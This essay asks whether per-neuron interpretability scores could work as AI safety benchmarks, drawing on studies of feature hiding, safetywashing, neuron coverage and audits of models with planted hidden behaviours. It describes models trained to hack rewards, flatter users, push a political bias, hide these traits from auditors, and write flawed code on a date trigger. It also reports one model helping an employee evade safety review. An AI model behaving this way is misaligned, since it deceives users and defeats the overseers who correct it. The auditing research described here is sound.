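Elhage and colleagues found signs that the activation function SoLU might make some features easier to see by hiding others. In Korznikov and colleagues' summary of the concern, weaker activations can mask polysemantic neurons without eliminating them. This probably happens through layer normalisation, which rescales a whole layer's activations to a standard size. SoLU alone made the models perform worse, and adding layer normalisation after it restored their performance.

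A layer of four neurons is enough to show how features could hide. In this invented example, one feature uses a single neuron and another uses a pattern across all four. Both have the same total strength before SoLU:

| | Feature on one neuron | Feature spread over four |
|---|---|---|
| Before SoLU | 4, 0, 0, 0 | 2, 2, −2, −2 |
| After SoLU | 3.79, 0, 0, 0 | 0.98, 0.98, −0.02, −0.02 |
| After layer normalisation | 1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 | 1, 1, −1, −1 |

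After SoLU, the first feature produces an activation almost four times as large as any from the second. Someone who reads the first neuron's top texts will see only examples of the first feature and conclude that the neuron has one clear meaning. But normalisation restores the second feature to the same overall strength as the first (the squares in each column of the last row add up to 4). The next layer can therefore use both features equally well, even though the spread-out one has become harder to notice.

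Nobody can tell from the share of readable neurons how much of this happens in a real model. The gain could be mostly real, with a few features hidden, or it could come largely from hiding the difficult features. Scores based on top passages are especially likely to miss hidden features, because they leave out the weak activations where those features would be. The same uncertainty applies to the higher scores that Bills and colleagues got with other activation functions.

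The Sparse Transformer blocks this route, because every neuron outside the top eight outputs exactly zero and normalisation can't restore it. The model could still represent something through the combination of neurons that remain active. Eight neurons chosen from 8,192 allow an enormous number of combinations, and a test that scores neurons one at a time would miss any meaning that belongs to a combination.

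## What would a safety benchmark have to show, and do per-neuron numbers show it?

Suppose researchers overcame these problems and scored every unit in two chat models under identical conditions, and one model averaged 0.4 and the other 0.5. The second model's units would be easier to describe. Whether it would also be the safer model is a separate question, and research on benchmarks suggests several requirements for answering it:

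| Requirement | What the benchmark's designers must show |
|---|---|
| A stated link to harm | A better score should mean less harm, for a reason they can explain |
| Different results for different models | Models that clearly differ in safety get different scores |
| Information beyond ability | The score is more than another measure of how capable a model is |
| Reliability | The same model gets about the same score each time |
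| Resistance to optimisation | The score keeps its meaning when developers try to raise it |

The most likely candidates for a benchmark are the average selectivity of a model's neurons, the model's mean explanation score, and the number of its neurons that respond to a harmful concept. This count is closest to the search for "neurons associated with ill intent" that Kran suggested in *Benchmarks for safety*.

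### The link to harm

Psychologists met this problem long before AI researchers because they cannot measure traits such as personality directly. Their term construct validity means the degree to which a test score is evidence about what it is supposed to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to language models and describes a benchmark as a task and a metric that together stand for a phenomenon. In the mathematics benchmark GSM8K, for example, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer school word problems, and the metric is whether each answer exactly matches the correct one.

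An explanation score has a clear task, predicting a neuron's activations from a description, and a clear metric, usually correlation. Both fit if the phenomenon being measured is how well the description predicts the neuron. But nothing in the task involves harm, so designers who want the score to measure safety have to supply the connection themselves.

Many ordinary benchmarks also lack evidence that they measure what they claim to. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% defined what they measured, but almost half of those definitions were contested, including that of "harmlessness". Only 53% offered any evidence of construct validity. An ordinary safety benchmark at least has face validity, meaning that it looks like a test of the right thing, since a model that gives instructions for a weapon has plainly done something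 unsafe. Selectivity lacks even face validity, because a neuron that responds only to full stops is as selective as one that responds only to the names of poisons.

The mean explanation score is indirectly linked to harm. Accurate descriptions might help an inspector notice a dangerous mechanism, which the developer might then remove. The score is therefore relevant to oversight, but a higher score reduces harm only if someone finds the mechanism and acts on it.

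It is unclear whether a higher or lower count of neurons for a harmful concept is safer, although this count looks like the most direct of the candidate benchmarks. Suppose two developers each make a model less likely to help someone build a bomb. One removes every text about bomb-making from the training data, and the number of neurons that respond to bombs falls. The other trains the model to recognise and refuse requests about bombs, and the number rises.

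### Counting neurons for "love" and "hate"

The DeepDecipher paper contains a real example of such counts. Garde and colleagues searched the six-layer model for neurons that respond to emotion words and treated the counts as a proxy for the model's "emotional specificity". They also reported counts for a few other words:

| Word | Neurons found |
|---|---|
| the | 1,976 |
| he | 254 |
| she | 126 |
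| love | 20 |
| happy | 9 |
| hello | 7 |
| sad | 5 |
| dream | 4 |
| hate | 3 |
| hola, morose | 0 |

The search takes one lower-case token and looks it up in the graphs that Neuron2Graph has made for the neurons. It can return neurons that are most active on the token itself and neurons whose response to a later token depends on it. A count of 20 for "love" means the word appears in the graphs of 20 neurons. These could include neurons that respond to affection, but also to the phrase "would love to" or a tennis score.

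Word frequency may explain much of the order of these counts, since common words tend to have high counts and "the" appears for more than a tenth of the model's 18,432 neurons. The order therefore doesn't show that the model is more loving than hateful. The counts don't separate emotion words from other words either, since "dream" falls between "sad" and "hate". The gap between "he" and "she" could interest someone looking for gender bias, but it could also mean only that "he" was more common in the texts.

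The zeros are no easier to interpret. A model may split a rare word such as "morose" into several tokens, and a search for the whole word would then find nothing, even if the model uses the word well. The model could also spread the concept over many neurons that all respond more strongly to something else, as superposition would predict. Garde and colleagues attribute the zero for "hola" to the training data, which its creators had filtered for English. This use of a count is more reasonable because it supports a modest claim about vocabulary that readers can check against the known filtering.

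Garde and colleagues also write that the emotion counts corroborate benchmarks for emotional intelligence in language models, but they counted neurons in only one model. To corroborate a benchmark, they would need counts from several models and evidence that models with higher counts scored better on it. They would also need to compare each emotion word with neutral words of similar frequency. Otherwise, a model trained on more novels might look more emotionally intelligent because it had seen "love" more often.

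### Models that differ in safety

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that several measures of the same thing should agree to some degree, which is called convergent validity. For example, if several benchmarks all measure mathematical reasoning, a model that does well on one should tend to do well on the others. The paper also explains that the pattern of agreement should distinguish one ability from another, which is called discriminant validity. Both ideas go back to a 1955 paper by the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl.

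The simplest check of a safety score is to apply it to two models that differ in safety for a known reason. A good pair would be the model trained to write vulnerable code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and a copy trained without that hidden behaviour. A useful score should differ between them. Published per-neuron comparisons have mostly involved models that differ in size or design, or that have random weights, so they provide little evidence that per-neuron scores can detect a difference in safety.

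An average over all neurons would probably fail the check even if the descriptions of the important neurons were excellent. Suppose that ten of the 458,752 neurons that Transluce described in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct drive a harmful behaviour, and that better descriptions raise their scores from 0.2 to 0.9. The model's mean score changes by

10 × (0.9 − 0.2) / 458,752 ≈ 0.000015

This change would be too small to show after rounding or to distinguish from noise. If each neuron's score had an independent random error of 0.1, the mean would have an error of about 0.00015, ten times the change. A team that scored a random sample of 300 neurons would have less than a 1% chance of including any of the ten.

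The mean would rise by the same amount if the ten neurons dealt with punctuation. The model would behave the same way in both cases, because only the descriptions have improved. Researchers could report the ten neurons separately, but they would first have to know which neurons drive the behaviour, and methods for finding safety neurons can produce very different lists.

It would also be hard to tell the same two models apart by counting neurons. A date triggers the hidden behaviour, and the harm is a flaw in computer code. Someone searching for neurons that respond to violence or hatred would have no reason to look for ones that respond to dates or code flaws.

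The closest evidence on selectivity comes from Leavitt and Morcos, who found that high selectivity helps with one kind of robustness and low selectivity with another, so a single ranking could not represent both kinds.

### Is it safety or general ability?

A score may also distinguish between models for the wrong reason. More capable models tend to do better on many tests, including some that claim to measure safety. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, use their title as a name for presenting such gains in ability as progress on safety. They developed a simple method for checking whether a benchmark is open to it:

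1. Collect many models' results on benchmarks of general ability, such as mathematics and reading. They used 12 benchmarks and 26 chat models.
2. Put each benchmark's results on the same scale, and find the weighted combination of benchmarks on which the models differ most (the first principal component). A model's result on this combination is its capability score.
3. Rank the models by capability score and by the safety benchmark, with higher always meaning safer, and compute the correlation between the two rankings.

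For the chat models, the single capability score accounted for about 71% of the variation across all 12 benchmarks, so it is a reasonable summary of general ability.

An invented example shows how the last step would work for mean explanation scores:

| Model | Capability score | Mean explanation score | Rank by capability | Rank by explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0.20 | 1 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 0.15 | 2 | 5 |
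| C | 0 | 0.25 | 3 | 3 |
| D | −2 | 0.35 | 4 | 1 |
| E | −4 | 0.30 | 5 | 2 |

The differences between the ranks are 3, 3, 0, 3 and 3, and their squares add up to 36. For *n* models without ties, the rank correlation is

1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) / (*n* × (*n*² − 1)) = 1 − 216/120 = −0.8

On these numbers, a developer could improve its position in the explanation ranking just by releasing a weaker model.

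Ren and colleagues found very different results for different benchmarks:

| Benchmark | What a high score is meant to show | Correlation with ability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | It gives answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | It treats groups of people equally in decisions | 33.2% |
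| MACHIAVELLI | It behaves ethically in text adventures | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | It doesn't just repeat the answer a user prefers | −66.8% |

For comparison, scores on the mathematics sections of the two main American college entrance exams have a correlation of 81.5%, so ETHICS and TruthfulQA are about as closely tied to general ability as those sections are to each other. MACHIAVELLI, the benchmark Kran hoped to improve by editing a model's memory, has a negative correlation, meaning that more capable chat models tended to behave worse. Ren and colleagues count any correlation below 40% as low, including negative ones. But the sycophancy test's correlation of −66.8% is still strong, and someone who knew only the models' abilities could predict much of their order on that test.

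They also measured calibration, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy, with two standard formulas. On language models, the first formula's scores had a 20.1% correlation with accuracy, and the second's had a 95.5% correlation. The second formula can work well for comparing calibration techniques on one model, but across models it mostly measures accuracy. Explanation scores may have the same weakness. They could be useful for choosing between two descriptions of one neuron but misleading for choosing between two models.

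Model size would probably affect any ranking by explanation score, since scores fell as models grew in one study and rose in another. Raw counts also depend on size, because larger models have more neurons. Llama-3.1-8B has more than 12 times as many MLP neurons as GPT-2 Small, so it could have 12 times as many that respond to "hate" even if the share were the same in both models.

Selectivity might do better on this requirement. Leavitt and Morcos greatly changed selectivity in some image classifiers with little or no effect on accuracy, so it doesn't simply follow ability. But Ren and colleagues warn that a low correlation with ability does not show that a benchmark is good. A benchmark that scored models at random would also have a correlation near zero.

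### Can anyone repeat the result?

Only 16% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Per-neuron benchmarks would need these more than most, although the three candidates differ in how much. A selectivity index is the same each time researchers run the same labelled texts through the same model, because no other model writes or grades explanations, but it can change completely with different texts or labels. Mean explanation scores can be fairly stable even when the scores of individual units are not.

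A count has no such protection, because it depends on a separate yes-or-no decision about every neuron. Suppose 20 of Llama's 458,752 neurons respond to a harmful concept, and a test finds all 20 but also wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others. The test would flag about 479 neurons, 459 of them false alarms. If a second model of the same size had 40 such neurons, the test would flag about 499. Chance alone could easily move either total by 20, so a benchmark user could not tell that the second model had twice as many neurons that respond to the concept.

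A stricter test would produce fewer false alarms, but it would also miss more of the real neurons. People could instead check every candidate by hand, which is feasible for 479 neurons in one model but would take a lot of work if the benchmark covered hundreds of concepts.

### When the score becomes a target

A public benchmark gives developers a reason to improve their scores. Ren and colleagues quote Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The concern is that developers will raise their scores without improving what the benchmark was supposed to measure.

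Selectivity is especially easy to target, since Leavitt and Morcos raised and lowered it by adding one term to the training objective. Changing the activation function can raise explanation scores, but judging by SoLU, part of such a rise may come from hiding the features that are hard to describe. One can also construct explanations that score well but mislead readers. A count can fall because a concept has spread over several neurons, with no change in what the model writes.

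How much this matters in practice is an empirical question, and software engineers have already studied it for another per-neuron number.

### The precedent of neuron coverage

Programmers often measure how much of a program's code their tests run. If a test never reaches some line, it cannot reveal a mistake there. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, pointed out that this measure is almost useless for neural networks. A network runs the same code for every input, and its rules are in the learned weights. They proposed to count neurons instead:

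neuron coverage = neurons that exceed a threshold on at least one test input / all neurons

The activations were first rescaled so that all layers could share one threshold. In a network of six neurons, coverage is 4/6 if four of them exceed the threshold at least once. If the threshold is raised so that only one neuron exceeds it, coverage on the same inputs falls to 1/6.

Ten randomly chosen inputs ran 100% of the code in every network that Pei and colleagues tested, but never activated more than 34% of the neurons. In the three ImageNet classifiers, they activated at most 1.5%. Pei and colleagues reasoned that each neuron tends to learn its own rule, so a test set that activates more neurons should check more of what the network has learned. Their evidence was that, in a 268-neuron network that classifies handwritten digits, two images of the same digit shared about 74 active neurons on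 average, compared with about 46 for images of different digits. This difference fits the idea that different neurons have different roles, but superposition makes it doubtful that each neuron has its own rule.

DeepXplore, a testing tool built by Pei and colleagues, searched for inputs that both raised coverage and made similar networks disagree. It found thousands of errors, including a self-driving system that turned the wrong way and hit a guardrail when the picture of the road was slightly darker. However, the disagreements revealed the errors. In one comparison on handwritten digits, the tool found 871 disagreements without the coverage goal and 776 with it. The inputs found with the coverage goal were more varied, which Pei and colleagues considered more valuable than a larger number of near-duplicates.

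Coverage resembles the proposed per-neuron safety scores in that researchers could compute it automatically for any network, and it rested on a plausible analogy with an established practice. The main difference is that coverage evaluates a set of tests, whereas Kran wanted to evaluate the model.

In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) checked whether higher coverage went with better tests. They altered sets of 100 images with two standard attack methods, which look for small changes that make a network give a wrong answer. They added a term to the attacks that rewarded more even activity across neurons and so raised coverage. By varying the strength of this term and other settings, they produced 2,095 test sets for eight networks.

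They then compared coverage with three qualities of the test sets. Eight networks, two attacks and four thresholds gave 64 correlations for the first of these, and they report the same number for the other two:

| Quality of the test set | Strong positive correlations | Negative correlations |
|---|---|---|
| How often the images cause errors | 2 of 64 | 33 of 64 |
| How natural the images look | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
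| How evenly the predictions cover the classes | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

"Strong" here means a correlation of at least 0.7. That is a demanding standard, but the measure would also have failed a more lenient one. For errors, the average correlation at each threshold was between −0.38 and 0.10. The sign also changed between networks with similar designs, so a tester could not have known in advance whether raising coverage would help.

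Some of the damage may come from how Harel-Canada and colleagues raised coverage. An attack that must also spread activity across neurons has less freedom to cause errors, and the average success rate fell from 65% without the term that rewards this spread to 35% when the term was strongest. The experiment is therefore better evidence against making coverage a goal than against measuring it. The researchers similarly warn that a naive attempt to increase coverage could sacrifice other qualities, but they don't call coverage useless.

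Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020), in *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, studied whether coverage correlates with the quality of the network itself. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) repeated their work on nine models and found that quality did not rise steadily with coverage. It also found no particular advantage in retraining a network on examples that raised coverage.

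### Coverage in language models

In *Antidote or Placebo?*, a different group (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared several versions of coverage on transformers, including Llama-2, BERT and T5. They started with 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly and made two sets of altered copies. In one set, small changes such as "Htow" for "How" left the model's answer the same. In the other, changes such as "medicwne" for "medicine" made the answer wrong. If coverage detects errors, the second set should raise it much more than the first.

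Both sets raised coverage for most versions of the measure, but the set with errors added only 0.32% more than the harmless one. Many of the differences were statistically significant, so the effect is probably real. It was larger in some settings, such as Llama-type models at the highest threshold, where the set with errors raised basic coverage by 0.041 and the harmless set by 0.019. In other settings, the sets could not differ in how much coverage they added, because the original texts had already activated nearly every neuron in BERT.

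The same measures were much better at detecting variety. In 26 of 33 comparisons, they correctly ranked a broad set of texts above sets made by repeatedly altering a small number of texts. In 30 of 33, they ranked the set that covered more categories higher. Using coverage to guide the search for new errors produced only slightly more of them (4.56% according to the abstract and 3.35% according to the introduction).

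*Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows that activation patterns can also help distinguish attempts to bypass a model's safeguards from normal queries. This method classifies inputs but does not rank models by safety.

Neuron coverage started as a measure of how thoroughly a test set exercises a network, but later studies mostly support a narrower use, as a measure of how varied the test inputs are. Researchers took three years to publish the experiments that cast doubt on the broader claim. That is a good reason to test whether explanation scores are linked to safety before anyone builds a benchmark on them, though it doesn't prove they will fail as safety measures, since they measure something different from neuron coverage.

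### A narrower claim: how easy is the model to inspect?

The best case for Kran's proposal also rests on a narrower claim, that per-neuron scores might measure how inspectable a model is, meaning how well people or programs can work out what its parts respond to and do. Inspectability depends on both the model and its descriptions, and it is relevant to oversight even though it isn't safety itself. A company with clear accounts can still commit fraud, but an auditor is more likely to find it. If two models were equally capable and did equally well on ordinary safety tests, a regulator would have some reason to prefer the more inspectable one.

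Explanation scores meet the requirements better for this claim. The task is closely linked to the phenomenon, because predicting a neuron's activity from its description is part of what an inspector needs to do. There is also evidence from models that differ in the relevant way. The Sparse Transformer's neurons scored far higher than those of an ordinary model that predicted text about equally well, so ability can't explain the gap. Safety claims lack the kind of convergent validity found in image networks, where the Machine Interpretability Score closely matched how well people could predict which pictures would activate a unit.

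The narrower claim still has two problems: latents from random models can score as well as those from trained ones, and a score may miss some features. Bean and colleagues recommend that designers state what a benchmark leaves out and measure the parts of a complex phenomenon separately. An inspectability benchmark would need to measure at least three things: how well the descriptions predict when neurons are active, how well they predict the neurons' effects on the output, and how much of the model's computation the scored neurons account for. A single average would not show whether the well-described neurons are the important ones.

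Current descriptions would also leave an inspector uncertain about much of a neuron's activity. At Transluce's average score of 0.61, predictions from a description account for only about 37% of the variation in that activity.

Designers would also have to keep the narrow claim from being presented as a broader one. *Safetywashing* describes how this happened with part of BBQ, a benchmark for social bias. BBQ's creators had included questions with clear answers as a contrast to the ambiguous ones that test for bias. Results on the clear questions have a correlation of 76.8% with general ability, yet Ren, Basart and colleagues report that developers such as Google DeepMind have presented them as a measure of safety. Developers could easily do the same with an inspectability score, by treating "our model is easier to inspect" as if it meant "our model is safer".

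Researchers could test the narrower claim directly by planting the same fault in two equally capable models, one with high explanation scores and one with low scores, and giving separate groups of auditors the same time to find it. If the scores measure inspectability, the auditors with the high-scoring model should find the fault more often.

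## Do explanations of neurons and latents help anyone find unsafe behaviour?

A simpler version of this experiment gives two auditors the same model. One can only talk to the model, while the other can also read explanations of its units. If the researchers know the right answer, they can count how often each auditor finds it, and they call the difference uplift.

How much an explanation helps an auditor find unsafe behaviour doesn't depend on its score. A description could predict a latent's activity almost perfectly without helping the auditor, and a vaguer one could still point to the right problem.

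### Audits of models with a planted behaviour

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes an early audit of this kind, which Marks and colleagues ran in 2025. The model had a hidden reward-hacking objective, meaning it sought high ratings by exploiting flaws in how its training awarded them. Three of four human teams found the objective. But auditors who know the objective can't repeat the search with a different tool, so human audits are a slow way to compare tools.

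Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, as the auditor. They planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, a chat model from Meta. Some copies flattered every user, others invented citations about AI safety, and others subtly favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, one using 6,000 training conversations, half of which showed it, and the other using 40,000 training documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess, again in two ways, which gave 56 models.

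The auditor could always chat with the model, and in most tests it also had one extra tool. At the end of each audit it made ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if any of them was right. Each combination of model and tool had 16 runs. These are some of the average success rates:

| What the auditor had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| A program that has the model continue many different texts | 58.0% |
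| A program that has the model write many user messages | 53.2% |
| A program that forces many different openings on the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Summaries of 50 earlier test conversations | 30.9% |
| Answers from the model after steering it towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools use only the model's inputs and outputs. SAE latents gave little benefit for any of the four groups of models. On average, the five tools that use the model's internals raised the auditor's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% in the group that was easiest to audit. In the two groups trained more strongly against confessing, they lowered it by about 3.5 to 4 percentage points.

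Latents did help in one case. Some models expressed scepticism of AI regulation only when discussing specific legislation. With one of these models, the auditor found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs using chat alone and in 8 of 16 using SAE latents, because latents about AI governance and criticism of government prompted it to ask about AI policy. Sheshadri and colleagues picked this example to show a tool working, and three other tools each succeeded 14 or 15 times on the same model.

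In another case, the latents were relevant but the auditor didn't use them well. The model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the given tests. The SAE tool returned latents for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the auditor kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. More accurate descriptions of the latents probably wouldn't have fixed this, though a more capable auditor might have. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that how a tool is set up for the auditor matters as much as the underlying technique, but they say this may change as agents become more capable.

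The design of the SAE tool may also have limited its usefulness. It showed which latents were active on 50 fixed prompts, but the auditor couldn't use it to check its own conversations. A behaviour that appears only in discussions of a particular law might not activate any relevant latents on those prompts. The SAEs were also made for the original Llama, so they may lack latents for whatever the extra training added.

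### Behaviours that nobody planted

Planted behaviours may be unusually easy to detect from a model's activations, because training on one narrow behaviour can activate concepts unrelated to the prompt. In one earlier experiment, a model had to keep a word secret, and a good way to find the word was to look for concepts that were active just before the model's answer but did not appear in the conversation.

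*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, August 2026) tested whether explanations also help with behaviour that nobody planted in the model. One example is a coding mistake by Gemma-3-27B, a Google chat model. The user's script contained a function called randomNum(max, min), which multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down and adds the second. With 10 and 2, it returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. Gemma misstated the range in 26 of 30 answers, but in only 1 of 30 when the parameters were named "a" and "b", so the original names probably caused the mistake.

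Karvonen and colleagues looked for many such cases by having Claude Opus 4.6 read models' answers, mostly to real users' prompts, and flag unexpected behaviour. An agent then edited each prompt in about 10 to 15 ways and measured how often the behaviour still occurred. Each edit could be turned into a claim known to be true or false, such as "renaming the parameters would change how often Gemma makes this mistake". A claim was true if the edit changed the rate by at least 50 percentage points and false if the change was at most 15 points.

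Many of the behaviours were harmless mistakes or odd choices in stories, but some were relevant to safety. One model helped an employee secretly bypass safety review and legal oversight. The investigation used prompt edits, not the model's internals, to trace this to an instruction to be "direct, honest, and bold".

A predictor model then estimated the probability that each claim was true. It always saw the original conversation, and in some tests it could also make up to five calls to one of three tools:

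- An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.
- A natural-language autoencoder (NLA) writes a free-form description of an activation.
- The SAE tool lists the 15 most active latents at each of up to 32 tokens per call, with descriptions from Neuronpedia.

With five calls, the SAE tool could return up to 2,400 descriptions for a single claim. The predictor wasn't allowed to change the prompt or the activations, because that would have let it run the experiment instead of predicting the result.

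The table gives the AUROC for 1,294 claims about Gemma, which here is the probability that a true claim gets a higher estimate than a false one:

| Predictor | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With NLA | With SAE latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |

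No tool improved on reading the conversation, and SAE latents and the NLA made Gemini clearly worse. The result was the same for a second subject model, Qwen3-8B. For Opus 4.8, the effect of SAE latents stayed between −0.005 and +0.004 when the number of calls and tokens changed. Karvonen and colleagues also had Claude Fable 5 search overnight for better prompts and settings, without success.

### Why the explanations didn't help

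The predictor, Opus 4.8, did take the latents into account. When given them, it changed its yes-or-no answer on 13% of the true claims and 8% of the false ones, usually to "this edit will have no effect". Going by the paper's percentages, it corrected about 56 wrong answers and changed about 82 right answers to wrong ones.

Karvonen and colleagues think the main problem is that the tools don't give the predictor the information it needs, which is whether the part of the prompt that the edit changes causes the behaviour. The tools' outputs usually mention both that part and the behaviour, but the conversation given to the predictor already contains both. The researchers checked this for the NLA, whose output is easier to read than a list of latents. Of 479 claims where the edit did change the behaviour, only three had an NLA description that explicitly stated the cause.

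Weaker hints appeared for 47% of the true claims and 30% of the false ones. If a claim is initially as likely to be true as false, finding such a hint should raise its probability only to 61%, since 47 / (47 + 30) = 0.61. Adding the hints to the predictions made from the conversation raised the AUROC by 0.001.

One example shows how a plausible description can mislead. Without naming a channel, a user asked what goals streamers on Twitch, a video site, usually set. Gemma called a tool to look up the channel "xqc". It had copied the name from another tool's default setting, and the behaviour disappeared when the researchers changed that default. But xqc is also a famous streamer, and the NLA's descriptions were about generating examples of famous streamers. Given these descriptions, the predictor lowered its estimate for the correct claim from 0.56 to 0.32.

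The same problem should affect latents. The description "names of famous streamers" could have a very high explanation score and still give no information about why Gemma wrote the name.

The study is a demanding test because some edits may have effects that nobody could predict without running them, so the best achievable score is unknown. It is also narrow, because researchers can find the behaviours' causes by editing the prompt, which favours a predictor that reads the prompt. In a comment on the team's summary, *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, a co-author argues that internal tools are more useful where such edits are difficult. For example, a model might avoid harming someone only because it suspects it is being tested. To check this without internal tools, researchers would have to build a scenario that looks real and gives the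 model a chance to do serious harm.

The co-author had still thought the tools could plausibly help in the easier setting, and became less confident in them when they didn't. The summary also lists all three tools as having helped in earlier audits of planted behaviour. AuditBench only weakly supports this for SAEs, since it found little benefit from them overall.

Another defence of these tools is that they give auditors ideas to test. Karvonen and colleagues examined four cases in which an NLA had led researchers to the cause of a strange behaviour. They described each behaviour to two older Claude models, without any information from inside the model that had shown it, and asked for five possible causes. In every case, the cause the NLA had revealed was among the first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. Four cases are too few to settle the matter, but they suggest that a tool's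 ideas should be compared with what a capable model would guess without it.

### Do better scores mean more useful explanations?

Neither audit was designed to compare descriptions with high and low explanation scores. AuditBench selected latents based on whether those active on the same token shared a theme, and Karvonen and colleagues used existing descriptions from Neuronpedia. Descriptions with higher scores might have helped more.

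*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) provides some indirect evidence. It tested more than 200 SAEs of seven designs on eight measures. One is an explanation score from a detection test, and several others test whether the latents are useful for a task. In one task, researchers suppress latents that respond to biology texts, then check whether the language model does worse on biology questions but just as well on other subjects. In another, a classifier that should recognise people's professions has learned to rely partly on their gender, and researchers remove the latents most closely related to gender to see whether this corrects it.

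*SAEBench* found that gains on the usual measures, mainly how accurately an SAE reconstructs activations and how few latents it uses, did not reliably lead to better performance on practical tasks. The Matryoshka design did slightly worse than others on those measures but much better at keeping different concepts in different latents. On several tasks, simpler methods outperformed SAEs. These results are only limited evidence about explanation scores, which are a different kind of measure. *SAEBench* also notes that explanation scores often differ little between SAE designs, which would make them a poor guide to which design is more useful.

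Some of the practical tests also have problems. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) found that scores on the gender-bias test could fall as an SAE received more training, as if an untrained SAE were better. A related test had the same problem. The Matryoshka design's advantage also appeared on other measures, so the evidence for it doesn't depend entirely on these two tests.

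Chanin's results for the explanation score were mixed. Five runs on the same SAE gave an average of 0.839 with a standard deviation of 0.004, so a difference between two single runs would need to be about 0.016 to be reliable. This fits the earlier finding that averages can be stable even when individual latents' scores aren't.

The explanation score couldn't separate similar SAEs. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka design, each from three random starts, and computed 34 measures at several points in training. Only seven measures differed between the variants by clearly more than chance, and the explanation score was not one of them. Chanin could check some of the other measures against artificial data with known features, but not the explanation score, because computing it requires real text. So it is still unclear whether an SAE with a higher explanation score has better latents.

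### Tracing an error to a group of neurons

Explanations of particular units also seem to have helped in some cases. Transluce described the neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct partly so that people could trace a model's errors. Its interface groups the neurons behind an answer by their descriptions and lets the user suppress or strengthen a whole group.

In a comment on *Introducing Transluce*, a letter from the laboratory's founders, a user describes asking Llama how many r's are in "berry". Llama answered zero. The interface showed groups of active neurons related to currency and Indian cities, apparently because "Rs" is an abbreviation for rupees. When the user suppressed these neurons, Llama gave the correct answer, two.

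This is better evidence than a description alone because the answer changed when the user suppressed the neurons. But it is one anecdote about one question. The user doesn't report suppressing an equally large group of unrelated neurons, which might also have changed the answer. Nor does the user report checking whether Llama could still answer questions about rupees. The user also knew in advance that the answer was wrong, whereas a safety auditor often has to discover the error.

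Choi and colleagues wrote their descriptions from each neuron's strongest activations, but they note that the behaviour they wanted to understand sometimes depended on weaker ones. A neuron with a high-scoring description can therefore still contribute to an error in a context that the description doesn't cover.

### Choosing latents for safety

Researchers can also search for units related to safety before they have a particular error to explain. In *Safe-SAIL*, Weng, Zheng and colleagues (2025) built a database of 2,059 latents (which they call neurons) related to pornography, politics, violence and terrorism in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small chat model. To find candidates, they had a language model rewrite texts about a harmful concept to remove the concept while changing as little else as possible.

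They counted activations on the original texts as hits and activations on the rewritten texts as false alarms. They required high precision but accepted low recall, because a latent may cover only part of a category. For example, suppose there are 100 pairs of texts about weapons. A latent that is active on 12 originals and one rewritten text has a precision of 0.92 and a recall of 0.12. It might respond only to explosives, and would be worth keeping. A latent that is active on 90 originals and 80 rewritten texts has a recall of 0.90 but a precision of only 0.53, so it probably responds to something the two versions share.

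Weng and colleagues later used explanation scores to grade the descriptions of the selected latents. They considered a description good enough for people to understand the latent if it scored above 0.2. The share of descriptions that passed depended heavily on the model that wrote them: 80% with DeepSeek-R1, 72% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 43% with QwQ-32B.

They also compared several SAEs trained on the same layer, to see which would give them the most safety latents. Each row of the table is a different SAE:

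| Input to the SAE | Latents active at once | Safety latents found | Their mean explanation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP output | 200 | 1,160 | 0.294 |
| MLP output | 500 | 775 | 0.308 |
| Token vector after the MLP | 200 | 505 | 0.341 |
| MLP output | 20 | 366 | 0.367 |
| MLP output | 1,000 | 264 | 0.378 |

The two rankings are exact opposites. Choosing the SAE with the highest mean score would have given the fewest safety latents, less than a quarter as many as the first SAE. This may be because an SAE that divides a subject more finely also produces more latents that are hard to describe. With only five SAEs, the pattern may not hold elsewhere. The language model is the same in every row, so neither the number of safety latents nor their mean score measures how safe the model is.

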